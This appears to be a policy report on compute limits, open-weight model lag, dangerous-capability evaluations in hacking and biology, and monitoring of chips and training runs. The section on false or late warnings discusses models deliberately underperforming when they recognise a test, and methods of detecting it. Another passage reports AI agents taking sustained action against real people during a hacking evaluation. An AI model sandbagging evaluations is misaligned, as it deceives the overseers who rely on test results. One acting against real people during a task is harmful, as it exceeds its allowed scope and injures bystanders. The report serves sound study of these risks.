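| General ability, models that fit on a consumer chip (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | A year or less |

The average gap in general ability since January 2026 has been about 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, whereas AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than before. These findings do not necessarily conflict, since they cover different skills and periods.

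Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports that open models have lagged by 3 to 7 months on Epoch's index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It warns that such comparisons use simple, standardised software, while developers now train their models to work inside more elaborate tools. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. The gap has looked almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers cannot study in advance.

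The estimate of a year or less for a consumer chip is shorter than the couple of years Toner assumed in her argument against nonproliferation. However, Epoch measured general performance, and a small model might lag further behind in a specialised skill such as virology.

Open release therefore comes before independent training at every rate in the first table. Compute requirements would have to fall more than 800-fold a year for an actor limited to 10^25 operations to train its own model before an open release with a seven-month lag.

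Compute limits could still lengthen the wait by slowing the developers who publish open models, but only if the limits are strict. In its data on model capabilities, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are all between 4 and 5 × 10^24. All four models would have been allowed under a cap of 10^25 operations but not under a cap of 10^24.

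Kimi K2.5 provides a rough check on the formula. It scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4. The margins of error overlap, so the two models are about equally capable. Epoch's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^26, and Moonshot used about an 86th of that. For a reduction of that size, the formula predicts a wait of four years at a rate of 3 and 13 months at a rate of 60. The actual wait was less than seven months. Much of the discrepancy probably reflects Grok 4's inefficiency, since OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with perhaps an eighth of the compute. A regulator using the formula would have to choose a value for C0, and the first model to show a capability may have used far more compute than the capability required.

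### Whether compute limits slow research

The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate, g, whatever the limit. But researchers need compute to try out new methods. If a limit also slows their work, g falls and the delay grows.

Barnett tested this by listing 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in their open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, less than a ten-millionth of the operations in the earlier example's run.

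Nine of the 36 innovations required a negligible number of operations. These were mostly ways to perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers did not need to train a whole model to check the result. Some still required a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, required hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed if total operations were capped at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or if hardware were capped at eight H100s. Either cap would have ruled out only about half the list. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. His result supports the research limits in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence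 Research Institute, where he works.

The catalogue omits most failed experiments, because published papers leave them out. It also omits later work to confirm that a method still helps in very large models, which may take far more compute than discovering the method. Both omissions make the catalogue understate how much compute research needs. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner. Barnett also counts every innovation equally. If the half that used the most compute produced most of the gains, a cap would slow progress more than his headline figure suggests.

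Research is using more compute too. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the total number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 operations and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress.

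Whitfill and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion for anyone who hopes to slow AI by limiting compute. They study the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In their model the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, and an algorithmic multiplier, A:

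Y = F(A × C)

The multiplier improves through experiments that use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run the multiplier's growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, the whole model reduces to one proportion:

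future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon, so its doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen. A capability four doublings away would then arrive after 56 months instead of 28. The delay is longer for more distant capabilities because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

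Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. The exact dates are already doubtful, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time of horizons since 2024 at 89 days. That estimate also weakens the premise that horizons have grown at a constant rate.

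The researchers checked one part of the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same methods but differ in training compute. As the theory requires, a given percentage increase in compute lengthened the horizon by about the same percentage in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. They do not consider this decisive, and it tests only the effect of training compute, not whether researchers with less compute would find fewer improvements.

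The two papers differ on whether experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference in their model. Barnett's catalogue suggests that people can find many good ideas with very little compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also let labour contribute. Slower growth in compute then has a weaker effect, unless growth in research labour slows with it.

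Extending their model to the example of a fiftyfold reduction shows how much the delay depends on this assumption. Suppose all experimental compute stopped growing, β equals 1, and requirements were falling threefold a year when the freeze began. The multiplier would then rise by the same amount each year instead of the same factor, so a fiftyfold improvement would take about 45 years instead of 3.6. If ideas depend mainly on people, it would take much closer to 3.6 years.

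The long delay would also require a freeze on research compute everywhere. A limit on the size of training runs restricts C but leaves developers free to run thousands of small experiments. A limit on one country's chips restricts both C and E there, but its researchers can still read papers from elsewhere. The evidence so far supports Barnett for most of the limits that governments have tried. The assumption that compute is the bottleneck is more plausible for a worldwide limit on chips, and will become more plausible in general if experiments keep getting more expensive.

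### How much time the American rule might gain

The newsletter ChinaTalk has estimated how many months the American rule of November 2026 delays Chinese companies' access to compute by restricting their use of rented chips abroad. A three-month delay means that the companies get in June the amount of compute they would otherwise have had in March. The estimate counts installed chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000, because smaller clusters are of little use for frontier training.

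ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models is about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. For every 10% of this rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping 30% would delay it by a bit over three months, and stopping 80% by a bit over eight.

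Nobody yet knows which figure is more realistic, and this uncertainty accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. The true figure depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants, how broadly it interprets the exemption for recommender systems, and how much computing power still reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the department will enforce the rule at all.

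The first reactions are mixed. According to the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, bankers are reconsidering loans to a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and provide computing to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Chinese companies are looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious links to China. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

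Even an accurate figure for compute delay would overstate the delay in capability. A laboratory gets closer to a given capability in two ways: its compute grows and the requirement falls. Suppose its compute grows by a factor of h each year while the requirement falls by a factor of g. If a rule sets the laboratory's compute back by d months and leaves g unchanged, then:

delay in capability = d × ln(h) / (ln(h) + ln(g))

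If a laboratory's compute triples each year and a limit sets it back six months, a capability arrives three months late when the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year, and less than two months late when that requirement falls sixteenfold a year. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about research, and the laboratory has to find its own algorithmic improvements, the setback also slows that work and the delay is the full six months.

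ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be narrower than the compute gap, because a trailing laboratory can learn from the leaders' discoveries, distil their models or use stolen weights. It adds that running such models for many customers would still take a lot of compute. A compute limit delays an attacker who is waiting to download the laboratory's open model by no more than it delays the laboratory.

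## Whether evaluations can give warning in time

AISI found that open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking four to seven months after the closed models came out. Defenders can use that time only if somebody notices the new capability early. A warning's value therefore depends largely on its lead time, the usable buffer in Toner's argument.

Evaluations can help forecast what a planned model will be able to do and can detect a capability in a finished one. They can also show how far open-weight models trail frontier models, or that a compute threshold is in the wrong place. The table estimates the lead time each of these uses would give for a new hacking skill. It assumes that a frontier model takes four months to train and test, and that an open-weight equivalent follows four to seven months after the frontier model's release.

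| What the evaluation supplies | When it is available | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a planned model's abilities | Before training starts | 8 to 11 months |
| Detection in a finished frontier model | By the release date | 4 to 7 months |
| Measure of the open-weight lag | Once an open-weight model has caught up | None for that skill |
| Evidence for moving a compute threshold | Once a model below the threshold has the skill | None if that model's weights are already public |

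The lag between closed and open-weight models on a given skill can be measured only after an open-weight model has acquired it. That is too late to give warning about that skill, but defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they are likely to have next time. In April 2026 AISI reported that a closed model had completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack, for the first time. In July the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Anyone who took the April result as a warning had little more than three months before a downloadable model could occasionally do the same.

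A regulator would check whether a compute threshold is too high by testing models of many sizes and recording the training compute of each. It would lower the threshold if models below it showed dangerous skills. Developers of models below the threshold have no duty to test them, so a public body would have to, as AISI did with the Chinese open-weight models. The law would also have to change quickly. California will review its definition of a frontier model once a year, and at current lags a skill could spread from the most advanced closed models to freely downloadable ones between two reviews.

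### Forecasts of hacking ability

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains the best public material for forecasting. AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each of its narrow hacking tasks, and timed real experts on more than a third of them. It then used a model's success rates to calculate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

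In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months among the best models. In February 2026 it revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

If the length doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from H1 to H2 is:

months = d × log2(H2 / H1)

Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. A forecaster who started from Sonnet 4.5 would have expected models to manage 8-hour tasks in late 2028 or August 2027, depending on the rate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so the example overstates the error. But starting from a model that could handle tasks twice as long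 would have brought the faster forecast forward by only 4.7 months.

AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, and it lists several weaknesses, including the small number of models and the use of expert estimates for the length of many tasks. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model, and METR had found a similar rate, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general. Such checks can show that a trend fits past results but not that it will continue, and two models departed from this trend shortly after it had looked solid.

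A developer should be able to make better forecasts for its own next model, because it knows how much compute it will use and can test smaller models trained in the same way. But developers have published little about how accurately they predict dangerous skills before a training run. Until they do, governments should treat a forecast as a reason to start preparing, and allow for an error of a year or more in the predicted date.

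### Detecting a new skill in a finished model

AISI tested Mythos Preview around the time of its announcement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts too.

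A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain the improvement, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to do.

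Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails ten times in a row might still succeed in a quarter of all attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that Anthropic said the same month that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clear answers to such questions might soon be impossible.

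In late 2026 AISI got a much clearer result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to gain control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

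AISI's result was strong evidence, but it came late, after OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If an open-weight model matches Astra after the usual four to seven months, it will do so between January and April 2027, one to four months after AISI's result. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level was weaker evidence, but it was more useful as a warning because it gave five to eight months of lead time on the same assumption.

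Problems during testing can delay evaluations. In August AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI has not said whether the pause delayed the Zero Energy result.

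### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, the important question is usually whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous biology.

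Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. They had a well-equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

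On other measures the models seemed to help a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, typically about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

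The trial was too small because its designers expected far more people to succeed. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. These forecasters overestimated how much the models would help, whereas projections from AISI's trends underestimated progress in hacking. A regulator therefore can't correct for forecasting errors by always assuming that danger will come sooner than experts predict.

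A standard formula shows how large a better trial would need to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p1 to p2, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.8 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and 1.4 times as many succeed with one, a study needs about 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference, roughly 20 times as many as in the trial. Even a study that large could not detect the very small increases in an attacker's chances that might matter when the possible harm is a pandemic.

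The models have also improved. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

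Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of the wrong choices to bad advice from the models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. The existing result is reassuring about mid-2025 models but much less so about current ones.

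### When test scores and measured uplift disagree

Models were already outscoring specialists on written tests when the novices in the trial got so little help from them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. In another AISI study, people without scientific training used either a frontier model or the internet alone to write a plan for recovering a virus. Those who used the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan.

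A model can greatly improve novices' planning and still have only a small measured effect on the whole task. Suppose 20% of novices can write a workable plan unaided, and 10% of those with a workable plan can carry it out, so 2% succeed overall. If a model multiplies the odds of writing a workable plan by 4.7, the share who can do so rises to 54%, and 5.4% succeed overall. The model has nearly tripled the number of successes, but in a trial with 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about four successes with the model and one or two without it, a difference they could easily attribute to chance.

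Hong and colleagues also point out that written tests tend to use precise questions from specialists. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. During the trial, participants became less confident that the models were helpful, and both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, however, people who consulted a model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published enough detail to explain the difference, and the more determined participants may simply have asked more questions.

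Newer tests are designed to be closer to real laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 points when a real laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one unaided. They often had the necessary knowledge, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and assumes that the laboratory's own decision was correct. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because the tidy images in published papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday work.

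Uplift is closer to actual harm than a test score is, but it takes too long to measure for controls to depend on it alone. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results nearly eight months later. If open-weight models catch up in biology as quickly as in hacking, an equivalent model could already be public by the time a developer had the results of such a trial. A high test score should therefore be enough to trigger measures that a developer can reverse, such as better protection of the weights and limits on who may use the model. The developer can then relax or tighten these measures based on evidence of uplift. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so a developer with a high-scoring model should wait for that evidence before doing so.

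Whichever measure they use, testers should specify whose misuse they are trying to predict. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that they record six facts about the assumed attacker before testing begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The novices in the trial worked alone for eight weeks in an already equipped laboratory. The result is therefore weak evidence about a trained biologist with a year to spare, and it may overstate the risk from novices who would first have to find a laboratory.

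### What makes a warning late or false

Most known errors in evaluations delay warnings. A common one is putting too little effort into drawing out a model's full ability. Results depend on the "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and instructions. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also matched the unimproved version's 25% success rate using only 13% as many tokens. An attacker might find improvements that the testers missed. Testers can respond by working as hard on the scaffold as a capable attacker would, and by setting the capability threshold somewhat below the level that worries them.

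An accurate test result can also be out of date within a few months. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. Full attempts with earlier models were cheap, so many attackers could afford a budget several times larger. Heim and Koessler recommend that developers repeat tests as tools improve. This works for hosted models, because the developer can add safeguards after a worrying result. For open-weight models, testers have to estimate future gains before release, for example by plotting success against the number of tokens and extending the curve.

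Tests also reach a ceiling, where they can't distinguish a good model from a better one. The longest of AISI's narrow tasks would take an expert about 12 hours. AISI limits the number of tokens on these tasks because, without a limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what the models can do. Harder tests are slow to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, and that the test took five months to build. At AISI's February rate, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled in that time.

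Evaluators can include tasks that no model can yet do, so that a test can still measure further progress. In a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite" (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*), so the first successes there would be a useful warning.

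A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform worse than it could, which would also delay the warning. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, but at the time of its trends report it had found no case of a model doing it unprompted during testing. It has tried to detect this behaviour by examining models' written reasoning and internal activity. Both methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures can look like genuine mistakes. The methods can therefore produce false alarms too.

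Hacking tests are more likely to give false warnings if they are easier than real attacks. AISI's simulated networks have had no human defenders, and AISI switched off the safeguards that would normally limit public users. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI plans to correct the error and test the models from both outside and inside the network. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might achieve more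 with a model than the model does alone.

Evaluations might give no warning about some dangerous models, mainly specialised biological tools, because no rule selects them for testing. A public laboratory could choose which models to test by what they are designed to do instead of by their training compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind intends to give it access to specialised scientific models as well as its general ones. The lab could also test the many biological tools that are already public, although it could not withdraw them.

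### False alarms and late warnings

A regulator who waits for certainty will usually act too late, and one who acts on every worrying score will often restrict harmless models. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* is the harm that a late response would allow, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. On average, it is better to act when:

p > F / (F + L)

If a late response would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability of danger exceeds about 5%, but if the two would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. There are no reliable figures for either harm, but a control that does more harm when imposed needlessly should require stronger evidence. Restricting access for a few weeks costs a developer some revenue and briefly keeps a useful tool from defenders. A cap on training compute stops every model above it, so it needs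 much stronger evidence.

So far, acting early on hacking seems to have been justified. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical level, and the Zero Energy result later supported that decision. The case for acting early in biology is less clear. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices, so the safeguards that several developers added to their models in 2025 may have been a response to a false alarm. But the trial's estimate is too imprecise to settle this, and the safeguards were already in place when better models arrived.

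False alarms do more harm when they are frequent, because companies and legislators may start to ignore them. Regulators can reduce this risk by making early controls temporary and stating in advance which results would end them. This approach would not work for a model whose weights are already public, so a developer considering open release should delay at a lower probability of danger than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

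## Whether regulators can monitor chips and training runs

Testers can examine only the models they know about, and a limit on training works only if somebody notices when a developer exceeds it. Officials could learn about a training run from chip sales, the chips' location, a data centre's electricity use, a cloud company's records or the developer's own reports. How much they would learn depends first on the size of the run.

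### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips follows from the size and length of the run:

chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a training run uses 40% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. The table's figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured. Its power figures are based on the 2023 cluster described earlier, which drew about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

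| Training run | Operations | H100s | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in American state laws | 10^26 | 32,000 for 90 days | 40 megawatts |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 for 90 days | 4 megawatts |
| Cap in the proposed treaty | 10^24 | 320 for 90 days | 0.4 megawatts |
| xTrimoPGLM, a large biological model | 6 × 10^23 | 190 for 90 days | 0.24 megawatts |
| AlphaFold | 10^20 | 1 for 3 days | About 1 kilowatt |

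By the same arithmetic, 750 H100s running for a year perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. A restricted customer can rent about that many chips, which together draw less than one megawatt, without triggering the new American rule.

A training run of 10^26 operations is easy to notice because few companies can buy or rent the 32,000 chips it needs, and a site that draws 40 megawatts needs a large grid connection. A run of 10^25 takes up part of a commercial data centre, where it could look like another customer's ordinary work. Runs below 10^24 need only a few hundred chips, and many universities and companies own that many. Most biological design tools and most fine-tuning fall into this range. Chips are getting faster, so each run size in the table requires fewer of them every year.

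Regulators may therefore be able to monitor training runs by leading developers, whose models attackers might later steal, download or misuse. They are unlikely to notice an attacker adapting an existing model.

### Chip sales and registers

Sales records show who bought chips and how many, and the number of chips limits what the buyer could have trained. A company that owns 3,200 H100s and rents no others would need about two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Officials could calculate such limits for every large owner, without seeing anyone's data or code, if they had the international chip register that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

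The records can't show what an owner does with the chips. A company that runs finished models for millions of customers may own as many chips as a company that trains new models. The records also become unreliable when owners resell chips or rent them out, and American records omit chips that Huawei makes in China.

Investigators have traced only a small part of the suspected illegal chip trade. The nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers through third parties.

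### Chip location

If chips could prove where they were, regulators would know when somebody moved them out of an approved country. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow response proves much less, since ordinary network delays could explain it. The regulator also needs evidence that the response came from the right chip.

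Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates where chips are from network delays and data from the chips. Nvidia (2026) presented it to data-centre operators in May as a way to monitor and improve their chips' performance. The operator installs a program on its servers, which sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the data include each chip's power draw, how busy it is and how well the connections between chips are working. Nvidia designed the software for maintenance, and it cannot switch a chip off, but thousands of closely connected chips working at a steady rate for weeks would suggest a training run.

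Nvidia has added a cryptographic authenticity check for its two newest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to the generation before those.

Operators could at first decline to use the software, which made it nearly useless against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. These companies will be able to show BIS, the American export-control agency, what chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia has also not given a starting date.

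Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent far more frontier computing than that, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced American chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

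The act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventories, which makes it less strict than its reputation as a chip-tracking bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March by 42 votes to 0, after choosing not to make location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory. That version also let the department accept companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's sources said the three chip bills in the package had changed little since then.

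The committee's text gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final act keeps that deadline and becomes law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound because an inspection the owner expects is weaker evidence of where the chips usually are.

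In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about it. Nvidia's decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for recent chips whose operators cooperate.

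### Electricity use

Officials and outside researchers can often find a large data centre without its owner's help. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on large sites to estimate that data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor accounted for roughly 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

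Electricity use shows how large a cluster is and roughly when it is busy. It doesn't identify the tenant, and ChinaTalk could describe the tenants of these sites only as "likely Chinese". It also doesn't distinguish training from other work, since chips running a model for customers all day can draw as much power as chips training one. A cluster of a few megawatts is hard to distinguish from the many ordinary data centres of that size.

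### Cloud customers

Cloud companies know more about the clusters they rent out than anyone except the customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that governments use this knowledge as they use banks' knowledge of their clients. Providers would identify customers renting very large amounts of AI computing, keep records and report high-risk cases. Governments would update the threshold for these checks as technology changed, so that few customers were affected. Officials could then deny computing to a particular customer without banning sales to a whole country.

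*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers: securing models and hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by withdrawing service. A provider can do some of this without reading a customer's data or code, because it knows the type and number of chips, the hours of use and some general features of the work. These features may show that a job is probably training, but they do not reveal what the model is for.

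Chip-hours give only a rough measure of training compute. A customer that rents 3,200 H100s for 90 days uses 6.9 million chip-hours, enough for 10^25 operations at 40% of full speed or 2.5 × 10^25 at full speed. If the customer also used the chips for experiments, training the final model took fewer operations. Each provider sees only the computing that a customer does on its service, and customer checks don't cover developers that own their data centres, unless those developers have to report on themselves.

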